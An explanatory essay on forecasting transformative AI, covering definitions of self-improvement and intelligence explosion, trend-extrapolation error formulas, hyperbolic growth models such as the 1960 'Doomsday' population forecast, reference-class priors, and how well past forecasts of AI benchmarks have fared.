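# Forecasting transformative AI when change may be too fast to observe

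## What is being forecast, and why might forecasting fail?

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Forecasters try to estimate when it will arrive, how fast it will develop and what will follow, so that governments, companies and households have time to prepare. They usually rely on the record of past progress. Some researchers doubt that this record will remain a good guide, because AI systems have begun to take over parts of AI research and might speed it up so much that years of progress happen in months.

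The doubt has become practical in late 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that in August Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and notes that frontier AI companies expect AI agents to build their own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. It also cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that AI is probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

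### Transformation, self-improvement and explosion

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives a more detailed definition, which any one of three developments would meet. AI systems might do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They might perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself drive the transition. Because the definition concerns effects on the world, a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities.

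Because this definition is broad, two forecasters could agree about every event of a decade and still disagree on whether transformative AI had arrived. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it "far from obvious" what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would mean. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

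Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. People may still do part of the work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term this broadly, including cases where humans do almost everything and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Other writers reserve it for the full automation of AI research. Because usage is inconsistent, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on a different term. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, rather than a single program that rewrites its own code, provided that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. AI systems could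 do a growing share of a company's research without meeting that condition.

An intelligence explosion is a speed-up from that loop large enough to fit years of AI progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the phrase this way in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* It goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine superior to people in every intellectual activity could design still better machines. Cunningham and colleagues use it more narrowly, for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, though Ord suspects nobody in the field expects that to happen literally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses it more broadly, for decades of scientific and technological development of every kind compressed into years or months. A probability given for an intelligence explosion could refer to any of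 these, and probabilities for different senses are not comparable.

AI self-improvement does not have to end in an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop would need to be to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. They calculate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. On these figures, the loop exists but cannot yet sustain an acceleration by itself. They describe the calculation as loose and say the return has been rising recently.

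AI could be transformative without gaining important new abilities or contributing to AI research. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a "cognitive industrialization" in which the tasks that AI can do today become cheap. If the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, a run that costs $1 billion now will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues consider some degree of this highly plausible even without such new abilities. It is less clear whether cheap access to present abilities would rival the industrial revolution. On Karnofsky's detailed definition, the answer would depend largely on how many jobs those abilities covered. An intelligence explosion might also leave most of the economy unchanged for a while. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which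 AI rapidly gets better at optimising AI research while its broader, economically valuable abilities lag behind.

### How would anyone know?

When 2036 was fifteen years away, Karnofsky returned to the subject in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, asking how anyone could tell that the world was heading for such a change. Forecasters can estimate when world population will reach ten billion by extending the trend from an existing count. Election forecasters have hundreds of polls, a fixed date and a record of how well earlier polls predicted results. For transformative AI, Karnofsky found no comparable quantity, such as a "weirdness of the world" that rises each year towards a known threshold.

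He hoped to use some underlying quantity instead. Someone heating water who recorded only bubbles would still have a flat line to extend at 150° Fahrenheit, but someone with a thermometer who knew the boiling point could foresee the change. Similarly, few people in January 2020 had any sense of a global emergency, but counts of COVID-19 cases, though still small, were already growing at a fast exponential rate. For AI, though, he thought experts would fiercely dispute which quantity to measure. Programs had beaten the best people at chess long before any could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, so nobody could count on AI progressing in order from school exams to Nobel prizes. He also considered that AI might first manage whatever a person can do in one second, then whatever a person can do in ten, and he expected that progression to be confusing to forecast from.

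METR later built a similar measure. To find a system's time horizon, it times skilled people on software tasks of many lengths, gives the system the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the system succeeds at a given rate, usually half the time. A 50% time horizon of 12 hours, roughly the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The system may finish much sooner, and real work is often vaguer than a test task. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months, but in February 2026 Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that the latest results showed the trend speeding up. Some published horizons are extrapolations rather than measurements. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolates from the 12-hour figure to 87 hours for a later model,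 Mythos Preview.

A capabilities index addresses a different problem, which is that any single benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) separates models only over a limited range. Weak models all fail it, and some years later strong models all score near the top, which is called saturation. Benchmark stitching combines many such tests into one scale. Because some models have been scored on several of the tests, a statistical fit can estimate which tests are harder and give every model a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is public; Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. Cunningham and colleagues name the index and the time horizon as the two common measures of AI capability, and warn that both have flaws.

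These measures help forecasters track AI progress, but neither identifies the level at which AI would become transformative. The AI Futures Project (2025), in its *AI Futures Model*, extends METR's series and then has to guess which time horizon would mean that a company's coding could be fully automated.

### Four families of method

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. It needs a series long enough to show a pattern, causes that keep operating, and a known value at which the forecast event occurs. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated the leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually, and found that it would reach $100 trillion, on the scale of the world economy, around the end of 2031. It gave this result only some weight, because revenue trends change all the time and no particular revenue marks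 human-level AI. Forecasters can at least check the shape of a trend. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several curves to each of four capability measures, compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI already performs with some competence and badly for tasks it cannot yet do. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, mentioned neither programming nor mathematics, so nobody could have extrapolated from its entries to the systems of 2025.

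A second approach asks people for their judgement, either AI experts or trained forecasters with a track record. Good judgement requires clear questions, respondents who have thought about them, and eventually observed outcomes against which to score the forecasts. Karnofsky suspected that AI researchers were answering surveys off the cuff, and the inconsistent answers in a 2017 survey of 352 of them support his suspicion. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061, but the median for automating AI research, which is one of those tasks, was about 2104. Respondents who instead estimated when all occupations would be automatable gave about 2138. Forecasters with a good record on elections have had many outcomes to learn from, but nobody has had one for transformative AI.

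Explicit models use equations to represent the mechanism, such as how research labour and computing power produce better software, and calculate what follows. Unlike a fitted trend line, a model can represent a feedback loop that has barely begun to affect the data. But the modeller must get the structure right and find values for the parameters. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. When it revised its model in late 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved about three to five years later, more because of better modelling than new evidence about AI. One of its forecasters then used his own judgement to lengthen his timeline beyond the model's output, mainly to allow for mistakes and omissions in the model.

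Deduction from general premises needs no data series, only true premises and valid steps. Good's 1965 argument is of this kind, as is Erdil's argument from the human brain. Erdil's argument shows that the following resources are enough for any cognitive task a person can do: about 10^15 operations per second to run, about 10^24 operations to train, a human lifetime's worth of data, and a learning algorithm compact enough for the genome to encode. Developers can already supply the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, so on this reasoning they still lack the algorithm. The deduction establishes that such a system is possible but gives no date. To get one, Erdil has to assume how much computation the search for the algorithm will take. This gives about a 20% chance of success by 2030. He halves that to about 10% for model uncertainty, then argues that the true figure should be higher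 than 10%.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Public discussion of fast AI progress tends to treat several difficulties as one. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reported that leading AI builders believed a threshold had been reached. It described an intelligence explosion that "transforms civilization faster than humanity can understand or control", a phrase that could cover at least three different claims about forecasting.

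One claim is that progress may be too fast to forecast from past data. People did nearly all of the research in the years the existing data cover, and the trends may not continue once machines do it. A second claim is that progress may be too fast, or too hidden, for anyone to observe as it happens. There is always a delay, called the observation lag, between when a capability exists and when a given observer has a reliable measurement of it. This lag can grow long when developers use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of AI research could occur without outsiders seeing it, and Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies' disclosures are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own metrics. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made the third claim famous, that future systems may be so far beyond people that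 nobody could predict them even in principle.

A chess program shows how these differ. Suppose its rating has risen by fifty points a year, everyone can watch its games, and it is still weaker than the best human players.

- A new training method adds three hundred points in a week and leaves the program just short of the best players. Past ratings gave no warning, but spectators see the jump at once and grandmasters can still work out what the program is likely to play.
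- The rating keeps to its fifty points a year, but the company moves the games behind closed doors and publishes them a year late. Anyone can extrapolate the rating correctly, and the play would hold no mysteries for a grandmaster, yet no outsider can observe how strong the program is today.
- The rating keeps to its schedule in full public view until the program is better than any human. Now nobody can reliably predict its next move, because a person who could do that would play as well as the program does. The forecast of its rating remains perfectly good.

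The claims, if true, would also undermine different methods. If past data stop being a guide, trend extrapolation becomes unreliable first, while a model that includes a feedback loop may still be usable. If nobody can observe progress in time, modellers can't use new measurements to correct their parameters, and forecasters can't use resolved questions to learn whose judgement to trust. A limit on prediction in principle would mainly affect forecasts of what advanced systems will do, and might not affect forecasts of when they will arrive. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. Anthropic's 26% figure suggests that the way AI research gets done is changing, which is a reason to distrust old trends. It has no bearing on whether people could predict a superhuman system, and the public knows it only because Anthropic chose to measure and publish it.

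## How far can a technology trend be extended?

Many technologies have become cheaper so steadily that people can forecast their costs from past costs alone. Gordon Moore of Intel made the best-known forecast of this kind when he predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have since tested the method on products ranging from beer to DNA sequencing, showing how well it works when the causes of progress stay much the same. Population and economic history are a harder test of the method because growth itself has sped up over long periods.

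### Steady improvement

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for forecasting the cost of a technology. They used yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, with records 10 to 39 years long. For each past year, they fitted each formula using only earlier data, forecast the later costs and compared them with the actual costs, a method called hindcasting. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

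In a comparison by Nagy and colleagues, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They dropped a formula that combined the two laws because it forecast so badly, even though it fitted past data well. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a formula will forecast well.

Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tied because production had grown exponentially in almost every case, and the two laws make the same prediction when it does. Suppose cumulative production grows by 20% a year while cost falls by 10% a year (both measured in logarithms). An analyst could attribute the fall either to time or to the growth in production. If production growth then rises to 40%, Moore's law still predicts a 10% annual fall, but Wright's law predicts 20%. The analyst cannot tell which is right from the steady years' data. AI forecasters face the same problem if research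 effort grows steadily for years and then suddenly grows much faster.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors in forecasts of this kind should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, which excluded crude oil and nuclear electricity, for example. For each one, they took six consecutive years of data, forecast up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated the process, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. Selecting technologies this way probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones would end up among the 53.

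Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then each year

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The effect of a shock persists: if a technology becomes unexpectedly cheap this year, next year's change starts from the lower cost. To forecast, one averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, and extends the latest cost at that rate.

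The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Over a horizon of t years, t new shocks occur, each with variance K², and together they contribute t·K². The estimate of the drift will also be slightly off. It is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and projecting it over t years multiplies that variance by t². Adding the two contributions gives

variance of the forecast error = K² · (t + t²/m).

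Forecasters usually have to estimate the volatility K as well, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by (m−1)/(m−3), which makes little difference when the record is long. Once the forecast horizon t is greater than the record length m, the t²/m term, which comes from error in the estimated trend, is larger than the t term, which comes from future shocks. For example, when a forecaster extends a ten-year record more than ten years ahead, error in the estimated trend adds more to the expected squared error than future shocks do.

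Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and over the 33 years of changes that Farmer and Lafond used, the drift was −0.10 and K was 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the expected change in the logarithm is −1.7, which gives a price of about $0.15. The bracket in the formula is 17 + 17²/33, or about 25.8, so the standard deviation is 0.15 × √25.8, or about 0.76. Two standard deviations either side of the forecast give a range from about $0.03 to $0.69. Actual squared errors across the 53 technologies were roughly twice what this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for those runs raises the standard deviation to about 1.03, and the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 from about 1% to about 5%.

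All of this assumes that μ stays the same, an assumption that holds up fairly well for ordinary technologies. If μ often changed, adding older data would make forecasts worse. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they could test properly. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to ruin the forecasts. At the longest horizons, where data were sparse, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, so these technologies showed no general tendency to accelerate.

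Farmer and Lafond also point out that the assumption could fail if the drift changes, in which case squared errors can grow faster than t². Over long spans, computing has improved faster than exponentially, so Moore's law may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less. METR's time-horizon trend may be another case, since its doubling time appears to have shortened.

### When the growth rate itself rises

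Suppose that growth feeds back on itself, so that a quantity x grows faster in percentage terms as it becomes larger. A simple equation for this is

dx/dt = a · x^(1+e)

where a and e are constants and a is positive. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^e. If e is zero, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If e is negative, growth slows as x increases. If e is positive, growth keeps speeding up, which is called hyperbolic growth.

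To solve the equation when e is positive, divide both sides by x^(1+e) and integrate. The result is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − e·g₀·t)^(1/e)

where x₀ is the starting value and g₀ is the starting growth rate. At t = 1/(e·g₀) the bracket reaches zero and x becomes infinite. This date is the finite-time singularity. It belongs to the formula, and any real quantity must depart from the curve before then.

Exponential growth never reaches infinity because each doubling takes as long as the last. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. When e is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. For a quantity that starts out growing at 3% a year, the table shows how much the date when it would reach infinity depends on e.

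| e | First doubling | Next doubling | Infinity reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years | 23 years | never |
| 0.1 | 22 years | 21 years | 333 years |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 14 years | 67 years |
| 1 | 17 years | 8 years | 33 years |
| 2 | 13 years | 3 years | 17 years |

A small positive e is very hard to detect early on. When e is 0.1, the growth rate rises only from 3% to about 3.2% in the first 20 years. That rise would be undetectable in a series as noisy as solar prices, where the standard error of the average growth rate is about 2.6 percentage points even after 33 years. A forecaster could reasonably treat such a series as exponential and still be wrong about its long-run course.

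Early data may not show whether growth is heading for a singularity or a plateau. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, compares two equations that differ only in one sign. In the classic equation for growth with limited resources, the percentage growth rate is (1/T)·(1 − N/S), so the quantity N levels off at S. If the minus sign becomes a plus, N reaches infinity at a finite date. But when N is 5% of S, the two growth rates are 95% and 105% of 1/T, and ordinary noise could easily hide the difference.

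Even where hyperbolic growth fits well, the equation may be only an approximation. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives a version of it from a more general growth law by assuming that the feedback term is small. That term becomes large near the singularity, so the approximation fails before the predicted date of the singularity. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that versions of these models that advance in discrete steps have no singularity. Real processes usually happen in steps, such as human generations. A quantity growing this way can still become enormous very quickly, but it remains finite after any finite number of steps.

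### The population forecast for 2026

The best-known forecast from this equation concerned human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, predicted that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They took 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years, the latest for 1958, and fitted the formula

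N = 1.79×10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an e of about 1.01, which means that the growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of people.

They also had a reason to expect this. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains that they thought humans could escape the limits on other species by communicating and cooperating, so a larger population would have more opportunities to solve its own problems. They expected the eventual danger to be crowding rather than hunger, and urged people to halve the birth rate. They did not literally expect an infinite population, and they chose the exact day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

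The forecast did well for more than 30 years. For 1994, about halfway to the predicted date, the formula gives between 5.6 and 5.7 billion people. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the actual population was then slightly above the forecast. Afterwards it fell far below it. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion, and about 54 billion for the middle of 2023, when there were 8.06 billion according to the World Bank figures that Yakovenko uses.

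Accounts differ on when the forecast began to fail. SciTechDaily dates the shortfall from about 1993, but *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports a clear divergence from the late 1970s. The growth rate helps to explain the difference. The formula implied that growth would rise from about 1.7% a year in 1970 to almost 3% in 1993, but Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that the growth rate peaked in 1970. Population was above the formula's curve at the time, so slower growth took about two more decades to bring it below. Anyone who checked only population size would have thought the forecast was working long after growth had stopped following it.

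The forecast relied on a loop in which more people would produce more technology, and better technology would support still more people. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that this loop broke when population growth slowed. Technology continued to improve, but it no longer made the population grow faster. In News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains more specifically that much of the earlier acceleration came from falling death rates, especially among children. Once few children died, further declines in child mortality could add little to population growth, and women can have only so many children. In practice, people chose to have fewer. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, close to the reduction that von Foerster and his students had called for.

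The equation had no term for any of this. In the same article, the economist Javier Birchenall accepts the mathematics but criticises treating a temporary demographic change as a universal law. A forecaster in 1960 could have asked what would happen to birth rates as people became healthier and richer, but could not have found the answer from the population totals alone.

The exact date was also much less certain than it looked. Von Foerster and colleagues gave no error range. According to Yakovenko, Johansen and Sornette later assumed singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and could fit each to the data with an exponent between 0.88 and 1.14. Changing the exponent by about 13% was therefore enough to move the date by ten years. Johansen and Sornette's own abstract gives 2052, plus or minus ten years.

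Yakovenko finds a larger problem when he includes older data. His curve for the years before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, but his curve for 1700 to 2000 does so in 2030. Growth shifted from the first curve to the second around 1693, which he attributes to industrialisation and fossil fuels. An analyst in 1690 with perfect records and the right type of equation would have been wrong about the singularity by 1,100 years, because the data showed accelerating growth but gave no sign of the Industrial Revolution.

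### One accelerating curve, or a few separate jumps?

The same method also gives a date for infinite economic output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) calculates that von Foerster and colleagues could have predicted it for Saturday, 23 July 2005, if they had had estimates of world output for the years 1 to 1973. Others have noticed that a similar singularity, for output per person in 2005, falls close to the 2008 financial crisis. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* regards the timing as a coincidence.

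Economists have nevertheless taken the loop seriously. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer argued that any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it, so a larger population should produce more useful ideas for everyone. When extra output mainly supports extra people, as it did for most of history, a larger population should therefore grow faster. Kremer found that pattern in estimates reaching back to prehistory. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Larger regions could hold more people, so they should have developed faster. By about 1500, the regions' technological ranking matched their order by size, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This comparison tests the mechanism separately from the shape of the world population curve, although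 it includes only a handful of regions. Kremer's fuller model allows population growth to fall when people become rich, so it does not lead to von Foerster's conclusion.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes three periods of roughly steady economic growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred or more times faster than the one before. In his account, growth jumped when a new way of producing things appeared, then settled at a new rate. Hanson tentatively suggested that another jump might come within a century and make the economy double in days rather than years. He had only two earlier transitions from which to estimate the timing and size of the next.

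David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, returned to a single accelerating curve. Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation, much as Farmer and Lafond add them to an exponential trend, and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, reports that the projection implies explosive growth by 2043 to 2065. In the related research he cites, "explosive" means that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. The projection uses no information about AI. The random shocks also don't account for the possibility that the equation itself stops applying, which is what made the population forecast fail. Karnofsky warns against putting much weight on the projection.

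Critics of these long-run curves object first to the data. Researchers have had to reconstruct world population and output in 10,000 BCE from scattered evidence, and errors in those estimates can make separate periods look like a smooth curve, or a smooth curve look like separate periods. Supporters can reply that the acceleration is too large to be explained by such errors. By Yakovenko's figures, early farming populations took about three thousand years to triple, but the world's population grew almost fourteenfold between 1693 and 2023. This is convincing evidence that growth sped up, but it offers little help in choosing between Roodman's curve and Hanson's steps, since both include a very large acceleration.

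Yakovenko's results give some support to the view that growth came in separate episodes, because the curve changes abruptly around 1700. They do not fit Hanson's account exactly, since population growth also accelerated within the periods before and after that change. An analyst can estimate when the next acceleration is due if growth follows one curve, but if growth comes in jumps, the timing depends on when someone develops the next important way of producing things, and earlier growth rates may not show that a jump is coming.

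The strongest objection to simply extrapolating the past is that fertility fell, which broke the loop on which the acceleration depended. Alexander replies that AI could repair the loop. A richer society no longer produces more people, but it could spend its wealth on machines that do research, which would produce more technology and more wealth. Karnofsky similarly thinks that the last two centuries, when the world economy grew at a fairly steady few percent a year, may be a temporary interruption in the acceleration that would end if technology restored the feedback. The argument is plausible, but it makes the forecast depend on what AI can do. Historical evidence that such a loop once operated among people doesn't give the value of e for AI research, which forecasters have to estimate from the returns to that research.

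### Which past cases should count?

A forecaster who wants a starting probability for transformative AI has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to learn from. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies suggest steady improvement with occasional breaks. Two hundred years of economic statistics suggest growth of a few percent a year, but ten thousand years of economic history suggest that growth can speed up dramatically. Past predictions of runaway change are also relevant, and their record is poor. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the doubling of coal production, predicted that technological progress would approach infinity by 2025.

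In 2021, Karnofsky compared several of these starting points. He estimated the chance of developing AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He took seriously the common reaction that these figures are too wild, and tried to work out what might justify it.

One possible justification is that if human history, past and future, spans between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, any particular century has a very small chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replied that the present century is already unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two hundred years than in all earlier history. He preferred to ask when humanity might found a lasting civilisation across the galaxy. Under assumptions he considered reasonable, the chance of this happening in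 a given century was about 1 in 1,000. He admitted that this was still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so he needed further evidence.

A different calculation counts the years that people have spent trying to build such AI. It resembles the classic problem of estimating, without knowing any astronomy, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from the number of times it has risen before. In the simplest solution, after N failures in a row, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(N+2). If AI research began in 1956, it had gone 65 years without success by 2021, and the same reasoning gives a chance of 15/81, or about 19%, of success in the next 15 years. Karnofsky cites a more careful analysis, *Report on Semi-informative Priors*, which put the chance of human-level AI at 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%, and at 20% by 2100.

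The result depends on whether the calculation counts years, hours of research or units of computing power as attempts. Research hours and computing power have both grown quickly, so counting either would place a large share of all attempts ever made in the coming decades, even if the count started at the beginning of civilisation. The calculation makes it hard to dismiss transformative AI outright, but it cannot show that the 8% estimate is right because, by design, it leaves out almost everything known about how AI works.

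Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes of this kind are mainly philosophical. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view, anyone in the debate has to answer three questions that technical knowledge alone cannot settle:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it?
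- How much of the past should a forecaster use?
- Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

Transformationalists have a lot to prove, because they have to defend a favourable answer to each question. Those who claim that the change is certain have even more to prove than those, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who have argued only that it is likely.

Fisher and Severini's last question is about the sign of e in the growth equation. The value of e is negative if new obstacles accumulate faster than people overcome them, about zero if the two keep pace, and positive if people overcome obstacles faster than they accumulate. As evidence that e could be zero or negative, they cite research suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so researchers would have to double their effort in that time to maintain the same rate of progress. This is a serious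 difficulty for any theory in which discoveries automatically make later discoveries easier, but a weaker objection to rapid AI progress, because AI could much more than double the amount of research done in 13 years.

Sceptical forecasts also need defending. The physicist Theodore Modis has long argued that growth under competition follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini note that about 92% of Americans now use the internet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity in the 2040s, maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long such curves take to flatten. Yakovenko's comparison of the two equations explains why early data may not settle their dispute.

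The more a forecast claims, the more evidence it should require. Anyone who names a date for explosive growth needs evidence that the feedback loop exists, that it is strong enough, and that nothing like the fall in birth rates will interrupt it. Someone who gives such growth perhaps a one in ten chance within a few decades needs much less evidence, and both the economic record and the short history of AI research are consistent with that view. Anyone confident that the economy will keep growing by a few percent a year until 2100 is also extrapolating, from about two centuries that followed a sharp break in the trend.

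## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

People have been forecasting the dates of advances in AI since the 1950s. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Since 2021, though, forecasters have more often underestimated the pace of progress, at least on tests of what AI systems can do.

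### From guesses to scored forecasts

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined older forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), starting from a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Many predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both expect human-level AI in about 20 years, their forecasts probably depend little on evidence about AI.

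Forecasts of test scores a year or two ahead are easier to check. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI made in one year the progress they had expected to take about four. They also guessed too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, predicting 57% when the actual score was 67.5%. But they guessed too high on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

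### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to compare them with experts. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and debated for four months (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

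| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 9% chance isn't necessarily mistaken when it happens, but all four surprises were in the same direction. The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so the outcomes were closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The evidence against the forecasters is therefore much weaker than those odds imply.

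The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect more change in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

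Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the results are little help in deciding whose view of the next few decades to trust.

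### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, a different group of 421 people made forecasts in a survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

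| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
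| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

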